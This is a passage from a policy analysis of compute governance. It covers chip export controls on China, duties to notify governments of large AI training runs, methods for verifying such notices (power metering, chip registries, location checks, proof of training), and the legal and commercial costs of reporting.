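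The Horinger estimate is the clearest evidence that the chokepoint still works. Horinger, one of China's largest data centres, has a small fraction of the capacity of its American counterpart, and Cottier and Bye expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that it will grow from 81,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. Comparing single sites is imperfect because China may spread its chips more widely, but the figures for Huawei's total output show a similar gap.

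The same estimate shows that the chokepoint can only partly support a notification duty. If all of Horinger's chips worked on one run at 40% utilisation, they would reach 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks and the compute used to train Grok 4 in about six months. Huawei would have to turn away the site's other users, and Huawei's software might not be able to handle such a run. Still, China probably has enough chips for training runs that any notification law would cover. Export controls can keep Chinese developers from matching the largest American runs, but they can't guarantee that other governments will be told about every very large run in China.

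### Whether using the chokepoint weakens it

Critics of export controls argue that each restriction gives customers a reason to find other suppliers. A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia buys from Huawei, and the sale funds Huawei's research and gives programmers a reason to fix its software. Beijing has told new data-centre projects with state funding to use only domestic AI chips, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2026 that the company had largely conceded the Chinese market. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, argues that Huawei became central to China's AI industry because Washington and American AI companies moved in November to close off smuggled chips, rented chips and the use of American models' output for training, all at once. Hugging Face suggests that AI development worldwide could eventually centre on China.

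Supporters reply that China was trying to build its own chip industry long before 2022. Belfield says it had tried for decades without success, and would still have an incentive to become independent if the controls went no further. Selling more chips would also help Chinese developers immediately, whereas any weakening of Huawei would take years. The controls do encourage China to replace foreign chips, but they also make this harder, since the restrictions on equipment and memory explain much of Huawei's difficulty.

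The evidence up to 2028 favours the supporters, since China, despite its money and determination, does not yet have a usable advanced lithography machine or enough memory. The critics' case is harder to dismiss after 2028, because a Chinese company that had to adapt its software to Huawei's chips is unlikely to switch back just because the controls end.

A condition that buyers can meet should do less damage than a ban, because a country that can keep its supply by notifying others of large runs has less reason to build its own fabs. But the buyer must trust the terms. A country that remembered how suddenly the American government cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models in June 2026 might look for other chip suppliers even if it met every condition. For now it would have few alternatives, since Google's and Amazon's chips depend on TSMC and Huawei has too few chips of its own.

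### Whether a domestic duty helps rivals

Many American opponents of AI regulation object that China might not follow the same rules. Dario Amodei of Anthropic partly accepts this objection. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's, and should therefore make that lead as large as possible (quoted in Qian, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*).

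The Institute for Progress puts the lead at only about six and a half months, slightly less than a typical frontier training run now takes. A 30-day wait before each run would use up about 15% of that lead if developers could do nothing useful in the meantime. A licensing authority that took six months to decide could use up nearly all of it.

Notice alone is much less of a burden than requiring approval, because no run has to wait for it. Opponents can reasonably answer that Belfield and others see notice as the first step towards approval. That is a much stronger reason to limit the authority's powers in the law than to reject notice.

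Qian doubts that any lead would satisfy those who want to get further ahead before regulating. People in Washington told her that stricter export controls would make the United States more comfortable with slowing down, but none could say how far ahead would be far enough. She thinks their anxiety rests on Chinese strengths that matter little at the frontier and on announcements that people mistake for results. Her argument is a good answer to those who would postpone every rule until the race is won, but it does not show that a long delay in AI development would be safe, because a six-month lead could disappear during the delay.

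Chip controls may also delay China less than their supporters hope. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training as China. The compute used in the largest runs grows fivefold a year, so a 16-fold advantage is equivalent to about 21 months of growth. The actual lag between the two countries' models is less than a third of that, and the institute attributes much of the difference to distillation.

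A duty to notify can cover foreign companies as well as a country's own. Under the European Union's rules, a Chinese company with European customers must notify the Commission, just as OpenAI must. But a Chinese developer with a large market at home could more easily afford to keep a model out of Europe and so avoid the duty.

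## How a government could check that notices are true and complete

A company that wanted to avoid attention could understate the size of a training run in its notice, or send no notice. In April 2026, Ansari found that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on compute figures that developers reported themselves. None had an independent technical way to check them.

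### Declared and undeclared runs

Erben and colleagues distinguish between checking the compute stated for a declared run and making sure that no run is undeclared. When a developer has declared a run, officials know whom to ask and which records should exist, so they can look for contradictions. They have no such starting point for an undeclared run, so to be confident that none has taken place, they would need to know where every large group of chips is and what it has been computing.

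The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) faces the same difficulty with nuclear safeguards, its checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Countries declare their material, and inspectors compare the amounts that enter, leave and remain at each site. This shows whether any declared material is missing, but not whether a country has an undeclared site. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared material without discovering its secret weapons programme. The agency now also uses satellite images, remote surveillance and environmental sampling.

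Officials could keep accounts of AI chips as they do of nuclear material, since few companies make the chips and each one can have a serial number. In some ways, though, AI inspectors would have a harder job than nuclear inspectors. Ansari points out that detectors can find nuclear material at a border because it is radioactive, but they can't find chips that way. A chip that has trained a very large model also looks the same afterwards as one that has spent months answering users' questions. The researcher Mauricio Baker, whom Ansari quotes, still argued that with some preparation the problems would be no worse than those that nuclear arms control had already managed.

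### Checking the compute stated for a declared run

The easiest check is for officials to estimate a run's computation from the electricity it used, then compare the result with the developer's two estimates, one based on the model's design and the other on the hardware. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence that the developer had broken the rules. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so a small gap is weak evidence. A developer that reported 9×10^24 FLOP for a run that actually used 2×10^26 would stand out, but one that reported 9×10^25 for a run that used 1.2×10^26 probably would not.

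The European Union can already make this comparison. The AI Act requires developers to document each model's training compute, training time and known or estimated energy use, and to give the AI Office this information on request. Suppose a developer says it used 50,000 H100s for 56 days. Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 4 imply about 1.26 kilowatt-hours for each hour an H100 runs, so the training run should have used about 85 gigawatt-hours. If the records showed 200 gigawatt-hours, officials would want to know what else was running.

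Officials could ask these questions sooner if notices contained more detail. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers also state the number and type of chips, their expected utilisation, the shortest and longest planned duration, and the expected completion date. But a developer that falsified all its records consistently would still pass, because every figure would come from the developer itself.

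Cloud companies can provide a second source, since their billing and maintenance records show how a customer's chips are connected and how long they run. Officials can use these records to calculate the most computation the customer could have done, though not exactly how much went into one model. Ansari rates this method as ready to use. It works best for developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their chips, and less well for Google, which is its own cloud company. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would often need help from other governments. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary alternative in which developers ask their cloud companies to confirm the figures.

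For a released model, officials can also use the rougher estimates based on test scores, which don't require the developer's cooperation. These estimates are more useful for choosing which developers to question than for proving that a developer has lied.

### Proving what a chip has trained

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a much stronger check based on saved states of the model. A model's parameters change throughout training, so their values at any moment depend on all the data and settings used until then. The proposal works as follows:

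1. At random moments, each chip's built-in software, or firmware, briefly pauses the chip and copies the part of the model in its memory. The owner keeps this copy.
2. The firmware calculates a hash of the copy. A hash is a short code that would change if anyone altered the copy, and nobody can reconstruct the copy from it. The firmware stores the hash on the chip or sends it to a server that the inspectors trust.
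3. The developer keeps a "training transcript", which contains the training data in order, the settings, and complete versions of the model saved at intervals. It gives the inspectors hashes of these files.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random from a registry of owners. They check the serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
5. The developer must match each hash to a transcript. Software then repeats short stretches of the training, from one saved version to the next, and checks that the results are almost the same. It does this on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connections.
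6. If the transcript is genuine, software on the same cluster can work out the run's total compute and other properties.

Repeating only some stretches of the training run saves compute, since repeating all of it would take as much as the original. The repeated results need only be close to the originals, because small hardware variations make even two identical runs diverge.

The method can also expose an undeclared run, because inspectors would find a hash that doesn't match any declared run. They would need to check only a sample of chips. Shavit calculated that if an owner had 100,000 H100s, inspecting about 770 of them a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run that went well past 10^25 FLOP within a month of its end. For a threshold of about 1.3×10^26 FLOP, 60 chips a year would be enough, because a larger run leaves traces on more chips.

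Shavit also estimated that inspectors would need to check 232,000 chips a year to find runs above 10^25 FLOP among 10 million chips worldwide. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the IAEA's 280 in 2021. There are now around 20 million AI chips, so the same calculation gives about twice as many inspectors.

The fifth step is the main weakness. Shavit adapted it from a method called proof of learning, which developers could use to show that they had trained a particular model. Other researchers found ways to fool the original version, and nobody has produced one that is both efficient and provably secure. A developer could help by committing to its data before training starts, but in reinforcement learning the model generates some of the data during training. Many existing chips may also lack the necessary security features. Ansari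 judged in 2026 that the method still needed research and had no version ready for frontier training.

### Methods for finding undeclared runs

An undeclared run could take place in a data centre that officials know about or one they don't. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that unknown sites are the harder problem. As a last resort, an authority can have a known data centre switched off. Governments can also stop the production of new chips because so few companies make them, but neither step would reveal existing chips at an unknown site.

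| Method | What officials learn | Who must cooperate | What it can miss | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' reports | Who rents many chips, and for how long | Cloud companies | Developers with their own chips; customers of several companies | The records exist, but a wider reporting system is only proposed |
| Power meters | Whether a site's power use looks like training | The site's owner | Some disguised training | Tests on single chips and simulated data |
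| Counters on chips | How many operations each chip performs | Chip designers and owners | Older chips; which model used the operations | Secure versions are only proposed |
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip | Chip factories, sellers and owners | Chips sold earlier; what any chip computes | Proposed |
| Location checks | Where a chip is | Chip designers and owners | What the chip computes | Nvidia has software; an American law is pending |
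| Satellite images | Large buildings and cooling equipment | Nobody | Small sites; what the chips compute | Researchers use them |
| Electricity records | Sites with high, steady demand | Power companies | Small sites; whether the demand comes from AI | Possible now for a rough search |
| Inspections | Serial numbers, signs of tampering and stored logs | Owners and their governments | Unknown sites; changes between visits | Possible now |
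| Whistleblowers | What staff know about a company's plans | Employees | Runs that nobody reports | EU law protects them |

### Undeclared runs at known sites

Ansari describes a proposal for cloud companies to count each customer's chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) and send warnings when the count reaches set fractions of a threshold, without seeing the customer's data or code. To catch a customer that spread its use across several companies, the companies would have to share their counts. Banks face a similar problem with customers who split payments to stay below reporting limits.

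Software can also help distinguish training from other work. In a study that Ansari cites, software identified AI training with 95% accuracy from indicators such as power use and network traffic, but the users were not trying to hide anything.

Power readings may be harder to fake because officials can take them with their own meters. During training, chips alternate about once a second between calculating, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated readings from a meter for a whole data centre. Their software detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator wasn't hiding them, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter needed to take only two readings a second.

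The most effective disguise tested hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the software still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small experiments, the disguise also increased the compute needed to train an equally good model by 93–267%. A cheating operator would therefore need roughly two to four times as many chips or as much time, which would make the run easier to notice in other ways. These results are promising but need confirmation in a real data centre. Other equipment whose power use rises and falls at a similar rate could also cause false alarms.

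Researchers have tested real hardware only on a much smaller scale. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the current drawn by one Nvidia H200 while it ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software separated training from everything else with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried a different approach on the same type of chip. The software learned from recordings of permitted work and flagged anything that looked different, so it needed no examples of cheating. It flagged at least 99.9% of five-second periods of training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. However, the method depends on the initial recordings being honest. If the operator trains a model while officials are recording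 what is supposed to be permitted work, the software may later miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. The test model had only 168 million parameters, and a frontier data centre would need sensors on tens of thousands of chips.

A secure counter on each chip would measure computation more directly. The H100 already has operation counters, but Nvidia designed them to help engineers find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure mechanisms on chips, and another four years to deploy them widely enough.

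### Chips and sites that officials don't know about

A chip registry like the one in Belfield's proposed treaty would show who owns each chip. Shavit suggests that an international group of governments should run the registry, because a single government can't follow a worldwide supply chain. Ansari thinks such a registry could work in the near term without fundamental research.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has already used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could identify most of the other owners, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. If those were H100s, about 1% of them would be enough for a nine-month training run of 10^26 FLOP. Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't reveal where they are. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only about 15%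 of the total, although it doesn't try to include smaller sites.

Location checks could keep a registry accurate. In one design, a trusted server sends a chip a coded question, and the chip sends back a signed answer. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

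The chip industry has disagreed about whether such tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements of the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Eastland reported that Nvidia announced at the end of November 2026 that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking software. The software can show the location of chips for American government audits.

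The Chip Security Act may not require electronic tracking, though, because the House committee's version would let the Commerce Department choose periodic inspections instead. Rehman argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because owners who know when inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand. Surprise matters even more for finding undeclared runs than for preventing smuggling, since a chip can be in the right building and still be training an undeclared model.

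Satellite images are useful because nobody at the site has to cooperate. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below that size. Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 H100s, which is roughly enough for a nine-month run at the old American threshold of 10^26 FLOP and far more than a run at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP needs. Satellites are therefore much better suited to finding runs at the American threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study and that larger sites could also remain hidden.

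Electricity records can narrow the search for data centres, but cryptocurrency mines and some factories also use a lot of power around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough that officials could investigate each one. There are far more small sites, and they leave fewer traces.

Employees may know about a run that no outside measurement would reveal. The AI Act extends the protections of the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. Reporting by employees is probably most useful for the largest runs, because they involve many engineers, managers and suppliers. It is less useful in a country where employees would risk prison for contacting foreign inspectors.

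Training spread over many sites could weaken several of these methods, because each site would look smaller. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. A model with 10 billion parameters would need about 170 trillion tokens of training data to reach even 10^25 FLOP. It is still uncertain whether this kind of training can keep up with the frontier. If it can, officials will have to rely more on registries and less on finding large buildings.

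### Accounting for 100,000 chips

Suppose a registry shows that a company has 100,000 H100s. Over 90 days, these provide 216 million chip-hours. The company declares one training run that used 86.4 million chip-hours, or 40% of the total. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, the run would have used about 1.2×10^26 FLOP.

The other 129.6 million chip-hours could have provided about 1.9×10^26 FLOP, enough for an undeclared run larger than the declared one. But a large remainder is normal because developers also use their chips to serve users and run experiments, so officials would need to find out how those chip-hours were used.

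| Possible use of the remaining chip-hours | Evidence that would help settle it |
|---|---|
| Answering users' questions | Traffic and billing records that match the number of chips |
| Research experiments | Logs of many separate jobs, with saved models to match |
| Another company's work | The lease, and that company's own records or notice |
| None, because the chips were idle or broken | Low electricity use, maintenance records |
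| None, because the chips had left the site | A count of serial numbers, location checks |
| An undeclared training run | Thousands of chips working on one long job; saved states that no declared run explains |

Officials would not have to account for every chip-hour. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take about 69 million chip-hours, or 32% of the total. If the company could prove that it had used 45% to serve customers and that 5% were idle, the remaining 10% could have provided only about 3×10^25 FLOP. That would rule out an undeclared run above 10^26 FLOP within those 90 days, but not one above the European threshold of 10^25, which would take only about 3% of the chip-hours. Checking that notices are complete at the European threshold therefore requires much more precise accounts. A run can also last nine months, so officials would need to add up the unexplained chip-hours over several quarters.

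If the company's records left too much unexplained, Shavit's method could help, provided the chips had the necessary firmware. Inspectors could choose chips at random and ask the company to explain their saved states, instead of following all 100,000 chips throughout the quarter.

### Strong proof and trade secrets

Giving an inspector more access makes it harder for a developer to lie, but it also increases the harm that a leak or a dishonest inspector could do to the developer. Training data, settings and model parameters are among an AI company's most valuable secrets, and a rival government would have good reason to want them. Ansari describes perfect privacy and perfect verification as fundamentally in tension.

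One possible compromise is to reveal only the total amount of computation, which a secure counter could report without recording the data or the model. But a total of 10^26 FLOP might represent one very large training run, a hundred smaller ones or months of answering users' questions. To tell these apart, officials would need at least some evidence of which chips had worked together and for how long.

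Some chips have a protected area called a trusted execution environment, which isolates code and data even from the machine's owner. In principle, it could produce a signed statement that reveals only that a run stayed below a threshold. According to Ansari, existing versions for AI chips can't yet cover work shared among several chips, and a frontier run uses tens of thousands. Shavit's neutral cluster would also limit disclosure, because the private files stay inside it and inspectors learn only the results of agreed checks. Both sides would have to trust the cluster's hardware, and someone would have to pay for it.

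*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design intended to work without a processor that both sides trust. A device on every data cable entering or leaving a data centre would record hashes of the traffic. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the operator could monitor the connection used to send them to make sure nothing else got out. Later, inspectors could choose some of the hashes, and the operator would have to produce the matching data inside a secure facility. If the operator had misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

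This would make it hard to take the results of an undeclared run out of the building unnoticed, but it would not directly stop the run. The device also can't help with a site that nobody has declared. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built it, though they expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

### A domestic regulator and a rival state

A domestic regulator can manage with fairly ordinary evidence, because it can demand documents, question staff and fine a company that lies. To hide a large run, a company would have to keep its records consistent with those of its cloud provider and power company, and keep its employees quiet. Ansari thinks that for commercial companies, cheating only has to cost more than obeying the rules. That should be achievable if the rules require only notice, because sending a notice costs so little. Companies would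 have more reason to cheat if a notice could lead to delays or expensive safety requirements.

Confidential information is also easier to protect when a government checks companies in its own country. Officials already handle confidential files on mergers and medicines, and a company can sue if they leak its information. A regulator that only wanted to check a reported total could therefore examine ordinary company records without waiting for special chips.

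A rival state needs evidence it can trust even if the other government is helping to hide a training run. That government might control the power company, the courts and the people who would otherwise report a violation. Ansari argues that chips still don't need perfect protection against tampering, as long as tampering leaves evidence inspectors can find. Even a powerful state would struggle to alter thousands of chips one by one. A hidden weakness introduced during design or manufacturing would be more dangerous, because it could affect every chip of that type.

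The methods a treaty would need most, including secure counters and proof of what a chip has trained, are among the least developed. If chip companies started work on secure counters now, the counters would be in wide use between about 2032 and 2034, according to an estimate that Ansari cites.

In the meantime, a treaty could use a cruder method. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes requiring owners to switch off chips when inspectors can't be sure what they are being used for, and having inspectors regularly confirm that the chips are still off. Inspectors can do this with existing technology, but owners lose the use of very expensive equipment, and the method works only at sites the inspectors know about.

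## Costs to research, commercial secrecy and competition

A duty to notify has drawbacks even if every developer obeys it. Staff must prepare the notice and answer questions about it, and a government office then holds commercial secrets. Companies may also worry about how officials will use the information, or whether they will soon need permission to train models. How serious these drawbacks are depends mostly on how much information officials ask for and what powers they have.

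### Paperwork for universities and companies

Compute thresholds keep most academic work out of the duty. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of H100s that did nothing else would take roughly this long to reach each threshold:

| Cluster | 10^23 FLOP (American order of 2023, biological models only) | 10^25 FLOP (European Union) | 10^26 FLOP (American order of 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | 1 month | 8 years | 79 years |
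| 1,000 H100s | 3 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 7 hours | 1 month | 9.5 months |

A university with 1,000 chips would have to give one project the whole machine for most of a year to pass the European threshold. A national research centre with 10,000 chips could pass it in a month, but would still have been far below the size at which the 2023 order required clusters to be reported, which corresponds to about 50,000 H100s.

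The lower threshold for biological models would have affected universities much more. The Commerce Department certified that its proposed 2024 rule would not significantly affect small organisations, but it based this on companies above the higher thresholds, and it described all of these companies as well-resourced technology firms. Non-profit status would not have exempted anyone because, according to the Federal Register text, "company" could include universities, research centres and any other organised group.

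If only five companies had to report, the official estimate implies that each would spend 1,000 hours a year on it, or $300,000 at $300 an hour. At Grok 4's estimated cost per FLOP, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $98 million, so the paperwork would add 0.3%. The same questionnaire would add about 3% to the cost of a run just above the European threshold, though the European notice is much shorter.

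Morgan (2026), in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, argues that politicians like disclosure laws in general because other people bear the cost, which therefore stays hidden. Morgan is a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, which litigates against business regulation. The argument justifies publishing estimates of reporting hours and checking them against experience, but it is a weak reason to reject a notice that costs a fraction of 1% of the activity it covers.

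*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that thresholds let regulators avoid burdening small companies, universities and individual researchers, because training a leading model costs so much. That will remain true only if officials raise the threshold as computing gets cheaper. Otherwise, smaller organisations' training runs would begin to exceed it.

### Whether notice discourages research

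A researcher might abandon a project because of the notification form itself, or because of what could happen after sending it. The form alone is unlikely to stop anyone who can afford such a large run. The US requirement was not a real test of either effect, because there were hardly any projects for it to discourage. No developer is known to have released a model above 10^26 FLOP until after the requirement ended.

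In Europe, a start-up that stopped training at 9×10^24 FLOP, just below the notification threshold, would probably be trying to avoid the heavier duties that begin at the same threshold rather than the notification itself. If notification and the heavier duties had separate thresholds, it would be easier to tell which was deterring research.

Companies have more reason to fear follow-up questions. The American proposal let officials add their own questions, so a company could not have known in advance how much it would have to disclose. The duty to report red-team results could have discouraged safety research in particular, because a company could have reduced what it had to report by looking for fewer dangers. A notice limited to planned compute avoids this problem because its content doesn't depend on test results.

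Rules that restrict research directly threaten it much more than advance notification does. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, describe the case of Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as an academic project. American arms-export law required a licence for such software, and Bernstein argued that he was not free to teach the method, publish it or present it at conferences. Under an advance notification rule, a researcher can still do all of these things and train the model.

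Developers can still reasonably fear what officials might do under other laws. After the sudden export controls of June 2026, a company might hesitate to tell the Commerce Department that it was about to train a model better at hacking. Lawmakers could reduce this fear by limiting how officials may use a notice, but they can't remove it while officials have those other powers.

### What a rival could learn

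A basic notice contains the planned compute, the dates and the location of the cluster. If the notice leaked, the compute figure would reveal little about the model's design. A pre-training run of 9.6×10^25 FLOP could use 4×10^11 active parameters and 4×10^13 tokens of data, or half as many parameters and twice as much data. The figure would also not reveal the training method or the source of the data.

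The dates have more commercial value, because a rival that knew when a seven-month run would start could estimate when the model would be ready, then bring forward its own release or cut its prices first. The location is more useful to a thief or saboteur. Satellite images may already show where a company has a large data centre, but not which building will hold its most valuable unfinished model, or when.

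A central register would also put the plans of every leading developer in one place. A hostile intelligence service could then get an overview by penetrating one government office instead of several companies. The American proposal would have increased this danger, because companies would also have reported how they protected their training runs and model weights. The Commerce Department called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public for advice on how to collect and store it.

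Section 705 of the Defense Production Act would have barred officials from publishing these reports unless the president decided that withholding them was contrary to the national defence.

Officials in other fields have a mixed record of keeping such secrets. Since 2018, Oregon has required drug companies to report the reasons for large price increases. By December 2023, companies had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets in these reports and the state agency had disclosed none of them, according to figures cited in the Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). California had to keep the names of charities' major donors confidential, but the attorney general's office made errors in handling them, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). The Oregon record covers deliberate publication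 and is weak evidence about theft by a foreign state, which is the greater danger for AI developers.

American companies sometimes argue that forced disclosure of a trade secret takes their property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. The argument is weak when only the government sees the secret. In *Full Value Advisors, LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2011), a hedge fund objected to reporting its holdings to the commission because it feared that publication would drive up the price of shares it was still buying. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that reporting to the commission alone caused no economic harm, because a secret keeps its value when the recipient must protect it.

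The court also noted that the reporting rules existed before the fund grew large enough to be covered. That part of the reasoning would help today's AI developers, who could say that they built their businesses before any such duty existed.

Developers have had little success so far in challenging even a law that requires publication. California's AB 2013 makes them publish summaries of their training data, including its sources, approximate volume and copyright status, according to Mondaq. xAI sued, arguing that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a federal judge found the property claim unlikely to succeed as xAI had presented it. The company had not identified its secrets precisely enough,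 according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published their summaries, according to LawAI.

### Misuse by officials

Officials could also use early knowledge of a powerful model for purposes unrelated to safety. They might warn a favoured competitor, help one developer get electricity and delay another's permits, or pressure a company whose products annoyed the president. Someone with access to the notices could trade shares in chip suppliers.

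One stated purpose of the American proposal was military. The Commerce Department wrote that the government must be ready to make sure these models were "available to the defense industrial base", and it wanted to know whether to encourage the development of particular types of model. Many people would consider this a proper aim, but a developer that refused to do weapons work would have had to tell a possible military customer what it planned to build. Congress could avoid this by basing the notices on a separate law instead of the Defense Production Act, and letting officials use them only to prepare for safety and security risks.

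The confidentiality rule in the Defense Production Act would have given companies little protection from political pressure, because the president could lift it. A company in a dispute with the White House would know that its plans might become public.

Governments can already favour or punish developers without notices, as the export controls of June 2026 showed. Notices would give them information earlier, and the harm would depend on who could see it. Because secrecy protects dishonest officials as well as developers, a law could require the agency to record who reads each notice, forbid it to share notices for other purposes, and let a legislative committee inspect the records. The agency could also publish the number of notices and follow-up questions without naming companies.

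The choice of agency may matter too. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, argued that oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). A civilian agency would be easier for Congress and the press to supervise, but it might be less able to protect the register from foreign spies.

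### Whether reporting leads to licensing

Belfield and some other supporters of advance notification want it to lead to approval of training runs, and Mark and Scher discuss such approval as a sound policy. Experience elsewhere suggests that reporting requirements often grow but don't usually become approval requirements unless lawmakers separately decide that they should.

After 50 years of merger notification, American officials still have to go to court to block a deal, although they did try to require a much longer filing form. Large investment managers have had to report their holdings since the 1970s and still don't need permission to trade. Oregon expanded its drug-pricing rules faster. A year after requiring reports on past price increases, the state passed another law requiring 60 days' notice before certain increases, but it did not require approval.

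Drug regulation is opponents' best example of a notification rule turning into an approval rule. Under a 1938 American law, a company could sell a new drug after a waiting period unless officials objected. Congress began requiring approval in 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. The existing system probably made the change easier, but the change still took a disaster and a new law.

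Four examples can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that a serious AI accident would create much more pressure for licensing than accumulated notices would. An agency that already received notices could set up a licensing system faster, which supporters would see as an advantage and opponents as a danger.

An American agency would also struggle to introduce licensing on its own. Mark and Scher argue that it would need new legislation, because courts are suspicious of agencies that claim major powers without clear authority from Congress. A notification law could state explicitly that training may proceed whether or not officials have replied.

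The United States doesn't require advance notification, but it has still faced complaints about licensing. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, accused the Trump administration of creating a "de facto licensing regime" through its secret and formally voluntary framework for reviewing finished models. Rejecting advance notification therefore doesn't protect developers from informal demands for permission, which are harder to challenge in court than a written rule.

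### Free speech and compelled reports

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects a right not to speak, so a developer could argue that compulsory notice of a training run violates it. Courts apply different tests depending on what the government makes someone say. Strict scrutiny, the hardest test to meet, requires a compelling reason and a narrowly tailored rule. For commercial speech, courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires a substantial interest and a rule that directly serves it. Some laws requiring plain factual statements face an even easier test.

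*Full Value Advisors* is the closest precedent for a confidential notice. The hedge fund also argued that reporting to the Securities and Exchange Commission was compelled speech. The D.C. Circuit rejected this because the commission was the reports' only audience. The fund did not have to endorse an opinion, and the court compared its reports to income tax returns. The court required only that the rule be a rational way to achieve its purpose. But it stressed that securities regulation has its own balance of concerns, so another court might apply a stricter test to AI reporting.

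The Oregon drug case involved information that the state would normally publish. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the law by two votes to one under intermediate scrutiny. The dissenting judge objected to making companies explain their pricing decisions, but accepted that the state could demand facts such as a drug's price and total sales revenue. A training run's planned compute and dates are more like those facts than like an explanation of business strategy. But the court relied on the drugs already being on sale. A planned training run may never lead to a product, so a developer could argue that a notice about it is not commercial speech.

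In November 2026, the same court made a distinction that matters for what a notice could include. It let California require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. But it held that requiring them to report their suppliers' and customers' emissions, or to assess their own climate-related financial risks, probably violated the First Amendment. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the judges objected to forcing companies to make predictions and value judgements on a politically contested subject.

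A compute estimate is also a prediction, but it concerns the developer's own plans and requires little political or social judgement. A forecast of how much harm the model might do is closer to the climate-risk reports. If officials want more than a basic notice, asking for existing test results and security plans would be legally safer than asking for a new essay on catastrophic risk. Confidentiality would help in either case by distinguishing the submissions from the California reports, which were for the public.

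The best precedent for a developer challenging a notification rule is *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*, in which the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities report major donors to the attorney general, even though state law required confidentiality. The ruling rested on the donors' freedom of association, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Invalidates California Donor Disclosure Rule on First Amendment Grounds* (2021). A notice that named every volunteer or donor behind an open research project would therefore be easier to challenge than one containing a compute figure, which reveals nobody's political associates.

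The law could still change. In June 2026, the Supreme Court asked the federal government for its views on the Oregon case, now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*. According to a figure Morgan quotes, the justices eventually take about 70–75% of such cases. According to SCOTUSblog's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O’Day*, one question is whether the state's wish to correct "information asymmetries" about particular products is enough to satisfy intermediate scrutiny. xAI (2026) told the court in a brief that compelled speech should typically face strict scrutiny and that the lower court's approach had no limiting principle.

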